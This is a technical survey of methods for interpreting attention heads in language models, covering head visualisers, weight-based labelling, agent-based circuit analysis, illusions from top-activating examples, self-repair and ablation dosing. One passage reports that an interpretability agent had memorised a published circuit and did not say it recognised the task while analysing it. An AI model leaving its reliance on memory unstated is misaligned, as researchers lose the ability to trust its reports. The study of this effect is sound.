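The public release of HeadVis contains the interface and a specification for the rest. Users have to write the code that runs their own model, and they need a trained dictionary of features to split attention scores into feature pairs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, has since done the first of these tasks for many open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced on June 9 that the site had HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

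Neuronpedia's version includes a finder that lists the top heads in a model by a chosen metric. Lin and Chanin demonstrate it on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. They sort the model's 192 attention heads by induction score and open one of the top heads, which shows the usual induction pattern on a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata".

A finder of this kind is good at locating more heads of a known type, but it would find a head only by chance if nobody had written a metric for what that head does. Neuronpedia also took all its passages from a version of the Pile, a public text collection, including those for chat models such as the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. The top examples for a head that matters mainly in conversations could therefore be quite unrepresentative.

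### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Two years before HeadVis, Kissane and colleagues had examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by hand. They worked from features instead of attention patterns. Their sparse autoencoders rebuild the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer together, so each feature's direction consists of 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice shows roughly how much of the feature comes from that head:

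share of feature i from head k = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σ ‖d(i, j)‖, summed over all 12 heads j

A head's share of a feature is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all twelve heads' slices. If one head's slice has length 3 and the other eleven lengths add up to 3, that head's share is a half. For each head, one of the researchers looked for a common theme among the ten features with the highest shares. The team judged what a feature stood for partly from the passages that activated it most. They therefore used top examples both to choose the features and to interpret them.

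The themes in the first few layers were mostly simple. For example, six of the ten features for L0H1 were variants of the word "of". Later heads had more abstract themes, such as comparisons of quantity (L8H8) or words like "if" and "would" that mark hypothetical events and timing (L10H5). The survey also found several known types of head. All the features for L4H11 pointed to a previous-token head, and eight of the ten for L3H0 pointed to a duplicate-token head.

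In the circuit for the Mary and John sentence, L7H9 is an S-inhibition head, but the survey associates it with phrases used in reasoning and justification, such as "just because" and "at least". Each description may be accurate for the text it was based on, but a reader who knew one would not expect the other.

All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads. From this, Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform at least two different tasks. They checked one head, L10H2, without the autoencoders. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They built a set of texts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating L10H2 raised the loss most on both sets.

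The researchers call their method a rough heuristic. Ten features are few, and the share is an imperfect measure of a head's contribution. If a head has one main role and several lesser ones, the main role could account for all ten features. Ten related features are therefore only weak evidence that a head has a single role, though unrelated features are fairly good evidence that it has several. This bias would make the 90% estimate for heads with several roles too low, but other errors could make it too high. The autoencoders may have learned some misleading features, and in layer 8 the researchers could interpret only 60% of 30 randomly sampled features.

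The count also depends on how broadly the annotator defines a job. The survey describes L8H1 as copying prepositions, including "with", "for" and "from". This is one job if the annotator groups the words as prepositions, but several if each word counts separately. The method also selects features that come mainly from one head, so it misses anything that several heads do only in combination.

### Naming a head from its weights

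A researcher can avoid the choice of passages by not using any. Elhelo and Geva do this with a method called MAPS, which turns a head's OV circuit into a table of tokens, much like the one McDougall and colleagues used to study copy suppression, with one row for each token the head could attend to. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, the method checks whether "Paris" is near the top of the row for "France", and so on:

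relation score = share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k highest entries in the row for s

For most relations k is 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. In the Pythia models, both words are single tokens in 32 of the country and capital pairs, so five correct pairs are enough to meet the 15% threshold. But when Elhelo and Geva filled heads with random numbers on the same scale as the real weights, none passed in five of the six models they tested. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, five random heads passed, compared with 250 of the trained model's 1,200 heads.

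They also tested whether the scores predict what happens when the model runs. Removing the heads that scored highest for countries and capitals reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed about the same. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. Removing the top copying heads had a smaller effect, reducing copying accuracy from 100% to 68%. These experiments removed up to 150 heads at a time, so they support the ranking as a whole more than the label on any one head.

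Because MAPS covers every head, it finds heads that studies of a single task miss. In GPT-2 small it identified 25 additional heads that copy names, suppress them or do something similar. These heads might be inactive on the Mary and John sentences and still matter on other inputs.

The first version of the method can find only the 20 relations on its list. For heads that do something else, Elhelo and Geva first look for the tokens on which the head acts most strongly:

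salience of token s = ‖e(s) W_V W_O‖ / ‖e(s)‖

Here e(s) is the token's embedding. For each head, GPT-4o is given the 30 most salient tokens, along with the five tokens that the head promotes most for each, and is asked to describe any pattern or report that there is none. It described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. For example, one head promotes a longer unit of time than the one it is given, such as "month" for "day", "year" for "month" and "decade" for "year". People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether a pattern was present.

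This version doesn't use passages, but its labels still come from the top of a ranking. Thirty tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the head may behave differently on the rest.

MAPS also ignores the QK circuit, so it doesn't show when a head will attend to a token. An induction head and a name mover could both get the label "copies names", even though one attends based on a repeated word and the other avoids a repeated name. No label fits a previous-token head, because a list of word pairs can't express "one position back". The method works less well in early layers, where heads often write information for later layers instead of promoting words. Context can also change what a head does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for mapping a word to its last letter correlated with the heads' outputs at 0.67 when they could attend only to the word itself, but at 0.36 when they could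 attend to the rest of the prompt.

### Several labels for one head

If most heads have several jobs, giving each a single name will leave something out. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, give each head several. They split the QK matrix into pairs of directions, ordered by strength:

W_Q W_Kᵀ = Σ λ_i q_i k_iᵀ

The attention score rises by λ_i times the current token's component along q_i times the earlier token's component along k_i. The OV matrix splits in the same way. For every head in Llama 3.2 1B, a language model described what activates each of the three strongest directions of each kind.

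One query direction in L11H25 has a label about festivals, particularly Christmas, and its partner on the key side has a label about months, holidays and seasonal events. In a text about Halloween, the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". This attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the λ for that pair to zero. Another query direction in the same head responds to phrases that give a place of origin ("from" and a place name), which a researcher who looked only at the Halloween example would have missed.

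Each label has a score for how well it predicts which passages activate the direction. The two festival labels scored 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. But Cho and colleagues warn that such scores don't prove a direction means something, because earlier studies obtained plausible descriptions even for random directions. Setting λ to zero gives better evidence. Many of the real directions scored zero, perhaps because they represent something more abstract than the words in a passage.

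This kind of automatic labelling began with neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the usual test, in which one language model writes a description from the top-activating text and another uses it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. In the first large study, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions with a correlation of at least 0.8 between predicted and actual activations. Automatic labelling of heads has been studied much less. Of the 16 studies that Feldhus and Kopf tabulate, two label attention heads, and one of these is MAPS.

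### Giving the job to an AI agent

An agent can write new text to test its idea of what a head does, rather than only describe a fixed set of examples. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, tests an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent starts with prompts from one task and the attention patterns of one head, or sometimes an MLP layer. It can then inspect attention on any text, patch activations between prompts, and project the component's output onto the vocabulary to see which words it promotes. After each round of results, it proposes several hypotheses and designs more experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the finished descriptions into groups.

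The researchers ran the agent on six published circuits. Two were for the Mary and John task, in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, and one was LLaMA 7B's circuit for the box question. The other three complete a range of years, form acronyms and name the colour of an object. GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit. This multiple-choice test is easy for the circuit about years, which has only two descriptions to choose from.

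The agent did fairly well but seldom matched the published account completely. Overall, it did no better than a baseline in which Claude wrote its description in a single pass from a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own tests. The scoring may understate the difference between the two, because it ignores how a system reached its answer. For L9H9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, the agent tried other verbs, three people instead of two, and companies instead of people.

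Even so, the agent labeled L9H9 narrowly, as a head that finds the human recipient of an action after "to". The 144-head survey describes the same head as one that copies, usually names, and does some induction. The agent had started from 20 prompts of one kind and tested variations on them, while the survey used features from ordinary text.

### When the published label is wrong

Some of the agent's disagreements with the published labels turned out to be problems with the labels. Earlier researchers had called L2H6 a previous-token head in the Mary and John circuit of Pythia 160M. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern, so the researchers checked 150 passages from the Pile. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. L2H6 may well act as a previous-token head in the circuit, but predictions based on that name would usually be wrong for ordinary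 text.

Some of the value fetchers in LLaMA 7B didn't fit their label even on the task it came from. These 40 heads are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it. The researchers tested each one on 500 box questions, and 28 of the heads attended most to the correct object on fewer than half of the questions. The share ranged from 90% for L15H5 to 2% for L14H13. L24H5's output most strongly promoted a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases.

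The model's own mistakes can't account for shares as low as 2%. It gets about a third of these questions wrong, and a head that faithfully fetched the model's choice would appear to miss only on those. A better explanation is that the original tests established what the 40 heads do together. Prakash and colleagues had shown that patching the group's outputs changes which object the model names, and a group can pass that test even if many of its heads contribute little or do something else.

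### An agent that already knows the answer

The score is also hard to interpret because Claude had learned about one of the circuits in training. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit, without any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their roles. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms. For the box task, it said it did not know the circuit, but from a single example it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

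To see how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the results of their experiments on the Mary and John task:

reported result = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed with α up to about 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the baseline. If Claude had relied only on memory, the noise would have made no difference. The stability at lower levels is harder to interpret, because the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise, or Claude may have filled the gaps from memory.

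The researchers therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, replacing one's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately and average the two effects:

distance between two heads = ½ (change after the QK swap + change after the OV swap)

Each change is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which, like the KL divergence, is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. A standard clustering measure then compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter groups:

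| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes, LLaMA 7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones every time, so they reflect something about how the heads work. But their scores are low, and close to zero for coloured objects, which means heads in the same group were often no more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Layer differences may explain some of this, because a head's weights suit the residual stream at its own depth. The test also doesn't use the descriptions, so a group of interchangeable heads will score well whatever name the researchers give it.

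## Where top examples mislead

Naming a head after something obvious that its ten top passages have in common can be misleading. Five years before HeadVis appeared, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this risk for neurons, rather than heads, in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

### One neuron with three meanings

BERT's final layer gives each sentence a vector of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections and read the sentences with the highest activations in each collection.

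For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked what a song meant, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, and one described a pilot who rammed a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they showed a character handling an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A reader who saw only one of these collections would have found a consistent pattern and missed the other two.

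The researchers then compared neurons with random directions, which are mixes of all 768 numbers with random weights. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones:

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
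| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns about as often as real neurons did, and the patterns were about as strong. On average, a pattern covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. A pattern among top examples is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each collection. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction often share a topic. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others, with the number of patterns per direction ranging from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

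Some meanings were consistent across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

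Newer methods face a similar problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, including how well a verbal description predicts when a feature is active.

The BERT percentages don't carry over to attention heads, which act on pairs of tokens instead of whole sentences. A researcher could still use the same control by collecting top passages for a head with random weights and checking whether they look as meaningful as the trained head's.

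### A head named after multiple-choice questions

A narrow set of prompts can mislead just as a narrow collection of sentences can. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. At the position just before the answer, a small group of heads attended to the tokens of option B and copied its letter.

QK attribution showed that these heads matched a "correct answer" feature at the option with a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Steering the "correct answer" features up or down on the options changed the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues label each head by its role on the prompt being studied, and generally don't expect that to be the head's only role.

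Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later named such heads "answer selection heads", meaning that answer selection is "at least one mechanism" they implement. When the name is used on its own, readers can easily forget that these heads may do other things too.

When Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads in HeadVis, none of its top examples was a multiple-choice question. This didn't surprise them, because such questions make up a small share of the data and a model is unlikely to use a head only for them. But the examples didn't suggest a better name either. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, and the plots of its queries, keys and outputs each showed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

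The researchers therefore used QK and OV attribution on a few examples from ordinary text. The OV circuit always copied whatever the attended token stored. The QK circuit used different features in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, but the features followed the same pattern. A feature at the earlier token marked some content as relevant, and a feature at the current token indicated that the model was about to produce content matching that mark. On this reading, the head helps the model repeat earlier context by identifying which entity is about to come up.

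This could be one function or several with a similar shape. The query feature for multiple-choice questions, for example, is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. To find out whether the head itself treats these features alike, Luger and colleagues passed them through its key matrix and compared the results:

similarity of f and g to the head = cos(v_f W_K, v_g W_K)

Here v_f and v_g are the directions of two features in the residual stream. The features most similar to "correct answer" by this measure also marked relevant content, and many of them were active well beyond multiple-choice questions. Their directions were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so the similarity came from the head's key matrix. The query side gave the same kind of result.

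Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. The description "content the model has marked as relevant" excludes very little, since almost any token a head attends to is relevant in some sense.

The similarity test can also mislead. The dictionary contains 10 million features, and a head's key space has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so some unrelated features will be close together in that space. The evidence is that the nearest features share a theme, but researchers judged that theme by reading the top of another ranked list.

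### A head with three jobs

The "line width" head also got its name from a single task. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to break lines in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the length of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers tested this on prose re-wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Some early heads attend from each line break to the previous one and help compute the width of the line between them.

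Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text and found two further behaviours:

- **Split years:** the tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- **Split words:** the head often attends between the pieces of a long word, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Together with line breaks, these accounted for most of the examples they read.

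Clustering evidence suggests that the year and word behaviours are separate, rather than one general tendency to join the pieces of a split item. In the HeadVis plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs, Luger and colleagues coloured each token pair by a simple rule about its text. The rule for years was a three-digit number directly after the token "1". The layout of the plots did not use these rules, yet the three colours formed separate clusters in each plot.

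Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated functions. They haven't run a more direct test, which would be to build three heads that each do one job and check whether together they reproduce the original.

Even a correct list of a head's functions can leave out the limits of each one. The examples and the QK attributions both suggested that the head joins any split year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The tokenizer splits 1990 the same way as 1980, so tokenization doesn't explain the cut-off, and Luger and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

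Top examples are a poor way to find a limit like this. They show where a head is active, so a reader has no reason to notice that passages about 1990 are missing.

Gurnee and colleagues had already found that looking at more varied text helps. Some of the heads involved in counting characters normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In files that list changes to code, the same heads attended to the string "@@", which marks the start of a block of changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into an ordinary wrapped passage, the heads attended to it there too, and the model became worse at predicting a line break.

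To check whether any odd string would have this effect, they tried 180 two-character sequences. Most only moderately changed the probability of a line break, which was 0.79 without them. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly strings from code or delimiters, such as ">>" and "||". Someone studying only wrapped prose would have had no reason to test these strings.

### Several functions without superposition

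In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some feature directions then have to overlap, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of others. Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but attention heads can be polysemantic without superposition.

Suppose a head writes 2 units along direction u when it joins a split year, and 2 units along direction v when it joins a split word. If u and v are at right angles, a later component that reads along u gets 2 for a year and 0 for a word, so it can distinguish them using this head's output alone.

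A neuron that responded equally to years and words would give the same output for both, so the later component would need a second neuron to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues define a unit as being in superposition when later components need other units in this way. By their definition, every polysemantic neuron is in superposition, but a polysemantic head need not be. They haven't determined whether the line width head is.

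Shi and colleagues use the word differently. Take two features and two neurons with these activations:

n₁ = (year + word) / √2

n₂ = (year − word) / √2

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But adding n₁ and n₂ and dividing by √2 gives back "year" exactly. The two features fit in two dimensions without their directions overlapping. Shi and colleagues would call these neurons polysemantic without superposition, while Luger and colleagues would say they are in superposition because neither neuron is enough by itself. They disagree only about the term. In either usage, a head with 64 or 128 output dimensions has room to keep several functions separate.

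That room also makes functions hard to count. Luger and colleagues point out that existing methods for breaking up attention layers learn features that each write along a single direction. These methods could separate the line width head's three jobs, but they would also split a broad function, such as copying any token, into many features. The 144-head survey used features of this kind, which is another reason for caution about its estimate that about 90% of heads in GPT-2 small do several tasks.

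### Functions that several heads share

Several heads can carry out one function together, an arrangement researchers call attention superposition. A reader could then study each head's top examples carefully and never see the function.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. It had 100,000 features, each of which could use its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They then trained a version that tied each feature to a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reconstruct the layer equally well. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

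Functions may also extend across layers. To reach the same accuracy, a sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately.

These results fit the idea that heads share functions, but they don't identify a specific shared function. A less restricted substitute should fit better anyway, and Jermyn and colleagues describe the single-head comparison as only moderate evidence for attention superposition. Luger and colleagues later say that nobody has confirmed an example of it in a real language model.

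Gurnee and colleagues describe three heads in one layer that help detect the end of a line by together estimating how many characters are left. The first gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it can't distinguish these cases. The other two vary most over different ranges, and the sum of all three separates every distance in the relevant range. Several heads also contribute to counting the characters already on the line. Five heads in the first layer predict this count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

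Luger and colleagues consider each line-breaking head interpretable by itself, so they don't count these heads as attention superposition. Reading the top examples one head at a time would still be misleading. "Detects that the line is nearly full" fairly describes any of the three end-of-line heads, but it leaves out the precision they achieve only as a group.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

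The last head in Luger and colleagues' study had no established name. The tokens it attends from and to most strongly are mainly place names, with some names of people and teams, so a reader might call it a place-name head.

One example didn't fit the obvious version of that idea. In a text about basketball, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. The researchers therefore wrote sentences with one item that didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to "Messi" instead of "Modrić", who had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to "Zambia", the only non-European country in the list.

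A follow-up test used 185 generated sentences, each stating that five cities were all in a certain country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head ignored which country a city was in, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's weights show how this works. Luger and colleagues computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, subtracted the averages, and measured how closely the two pointed in the same direction:

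| Comparison | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

A country and its cities have somewhat similar representations in the residual stream. The head's query and key matrices turn that similarity into a lower attention score, while leaving the scores of foreign cities almost unchanged. The head therefore seems to pick out the foreign city by suppressing the local ones. Ignoring other tokens, if the four local cities have scores of −2 and the foreign one has 0, the softmax gives the foreign city a weight of about 0.65 and each local city about 0.09.

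Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. This head suppresses attention to matching items, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 small makes a word less likely in the output. The name describes only the QK circuit, so a reader can't infer from it what the head writes.

Knowing the rule did not make the top examples easy to interpret. Some had nothing to do with places, and others linked places from one region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues believe they have found only part of what the head does with places, and that this part does not fully explain even the examples about places.

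One puzzling example did become clearer. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a". QK attribution showed that the strongest contribution came from a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" paired with one for Zambia at "a".

The researchers tested this by replacing the country's name. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 with "Ivory Coast" to 0.08 with "Zambia" and 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. For the other 51 African countries they tried, the median attention was 0.27.

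Same-set suppression can explain why Zambia scores below the other countries, but something else must explain why Ivory Coast scores so far above them. Neither Ivory Coast nor a typical replacement country is Zambia, yet the median replacement removed more than two-thirds of the attention.

The country that doesn't belong is also the one attending in this example, whereas in the test sentences about cities, the item that didn't belong received the attention. Luger and colleagues regard both as cases of a broader behaviour.

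Rereading the passage would not have revealed the Zambia feature at "a", because the displayed text shows only the token the model received. A head in a middle layer also reads what earlier layers have added to that token.

### What weaker activations can reveal

Top examples also leave out text that produces moderate activations. In a text classifier studied in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest activations were on text about nuclear weapons, such as a mention of "atomic bombs". Its weaker activations were on text about international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature responded most to the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker activations were on text about spacecraft.

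These two cases may involve different mistakes. "Nuclear weapons" could be too narrow a name for a feature that represents conflict. The unrelated text below the Space Shuttle examples could come from a second function, or from noise.

Researchers usually check a name by asking raters how well it describes the inputs that produce the strongest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises studies that test neuron descriptions this way. The test doesn't show whether a description fits the inputs that activate the neuron more weakly, or whether everything that fits the description activates the neuron. The paper instead measures the correlation between description and activation across all inputs.

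To describe a head accurately, we need to know both how much of its activity a behaviour accounts for and how consistently the head performs it. The prompts used to identify the "answer selection" head showed that it acts on multiple-choice questions, but not how much of its activity they account for. The passages used to identify the year behaviour showed that the head joins split years, but not whether it joins all of them.

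Sometimes the important information is how an activation varies. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed loosely related to line breaks, and couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. Tests on synthetic text showed that the features tracked different quantities. One group of features tracked how many characters were left when a line ended early. This helps the model predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit in that space.

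It is less clear how often attention heads have a function that shows only in their weak activations. Luger and colleagues want to find a behaviour that appears only in the weak activations of many heads, each of which looks interpretable from its strongest activations, but they have not reported one.

### The case for reading them anyway

Once a script has run a model over a dataset, a researcher can read any head's top examples in minutes, and Lin and Chanin have published pages of these examples for tens of thousands of heads. By comparison, the study of line breaking needed purpose-built datasets, probes and interventions to explain one behaviour.

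Strong attention is also a sensible place to start, because a head multiplies each token's contribution to its output by the attention weight on that token. Other things being equal, the strongest cases have the largest effect on the model.

Reading top examples has also worked. It revealed the ordinary matches of the induction head that copies line breaks in verse and showed that the word "gleam" needed another explanation. All three functions of the line width head could be seen from which tokens attended to which, before any clustering. Even for the place-name head, the idea for the 185 test sentences came from an example about basketball.

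*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats reading top examples as a way to generate hypotheses. It attributes many of the method's faults to the examples showing only what accompanies an activation, not what causes it. The basketball example suggested a rule, which the researchers then tested by writing sentences that could have contradicted it.

A hypothesis can be tested this way only if it is specific enough to predict what the head will do on each new sentence, as "attends more to the foreign city than to the local ones" does. Luger and colleagues don't yet have such a description of the answer selection head. They note that if they did, they could check every example in the dataset against it, or have another model do so.

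## What ablation, attribution and patching can establish about a head's role

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these heads raise the correct name's logit more directly than any others. Later heads made up for most of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

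### How later heads hide an ablation

Two groups of heads compensate when the main name movers are ablated. Backup name movers, which normally add little to the answer, copy the correct name. The suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, have less to suppress because the main name movers no longer predict that name. L10H7 even began to favour the correct name.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair came from each later head:

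share of the repair from head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i), summed over all later heads

Here x and y are a head's direct contributions to the logit difference before and after the ablation. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

Invented figures that match both results show how much an ablation can understate the name movers' contribution. Suppose they contribute 4.00 to the logit difference of 3.56. Without repair, removing them would leave −0.44, and the model would prefer the wrong name. But if the backup heads contribute 2.32 more and the suppressing heads subtract 1.50 less, the difference is 3.38. The measured drop is then 0.18, less than a twentieth of the name movers' contribution. The suppressing heads account for 1.50 of the 3.82 repaired, or 39%.

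The same thing can happen between the suppressing heads. Once L10H7 has suppressed a word, the model predicts it less strongly, so L11H10 suppresses it less. Removing L10H7 leaves the prediction strong, and L11H10 often suppresses it instead.

The trigger for the backup heads is less clear. When the name movers copy "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary". McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that points towards Mary's logit, but this barely affected most of the backup heads. They must respond to some other, still unidentified part of that output.

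A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a head is unimportant. Removing GPT-2 small's top five induction heads reduced copying by 60.8%, and even that could understate their importance. A large effect shows that the model needs the head on the tested text, but not what the head does. For example, removing a head that points to "Mary" can cause the same mistake as removing one that copies "Mary".

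### Zero, mean and the strength of an ablation

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual replacements on one scale. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and record a component's activation on each. If the researcher replaces the activation on the first prompt with a value v, the dose is:

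λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the second activation minus the first. An untouched component has a dose of 1. At 0 it no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at −1 it has the activation from the opposite prompt.

Suppose the activation is 10 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, so m is 7 and Δ is −6. If the component's average over a large dataset is 8, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.33, which leaves a third of the signal in place. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2.33, which does more than remove the signal, pushing the activation well past its value on the false statement. For a component whose midpoint is near zero and whose average is far from that midpoint, zero ablation would give the dose closer to zero.

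Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study self-repair in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the dose to these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later components, mostly neurons and single directions rather than whole heads. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

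contribution at dose λ = own + γ · λ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, since it opposes the signal. With "own" at 1 and γ at −1, it contributes 0 in the untouched model and 1 when the signal is removed. A researcher who compared only these two cases would think a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule in both.

Of the 68 components, 52 were counterweights. The method could test ten heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John sentence. Seven of them followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs when opposition that was always present is released.

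The rule predicted the effects of intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. But it holds only between the two natural activations. The response levels off outside that range, and zero ablation may put the activation there. The researchers also chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ among other components.

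Direct logit attribution avoids these problems because it does not alter the model, but it assigns low scores to heads that act through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that this has distorted research on self-repair. Earlier researchers all measured repair by direct attribution, which becomes less reliable in layers further from the output, and every compensating component they found was in a late layer.

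### Attention weight and causal effect

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect about a head. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) examines how well they predict the results of interventions in Laya, a model with 421 million parameters. Laya is an encoder, so it reads a whole text at once and does not generate text. It answers a question by scoring several options, each with a name and a description, and computes each score at a marker token in front of the option.

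On 320 questions in which every name had been moved to a different option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name instead of the description 66.9% of the time. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced the rate to 16.2% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered questions.

Across blocks of four layers, the amount of attention to the names correlated at 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. But across the model's 448 heads, attention to the names had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of ablating the head, so a high share of attention, such as the 74.8% that one head put on the names, did not indicate how much the head mattered.

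No head mattered much by itself. Removing the most influential one lowered the rate by 8.8 percentage points. The researchers then removed groups of heads and tested the model on types of question they had not used for the ranking:

| Heads removed | Followed the name: top-ranked heads removed | Followed the name: random heads removed | Accuracy on unaltered questions without the top-ranked heads |
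|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% |

These are mean ablations. With zeros instead, removing the top ten gave 65.0%, so the choice made little difference here.

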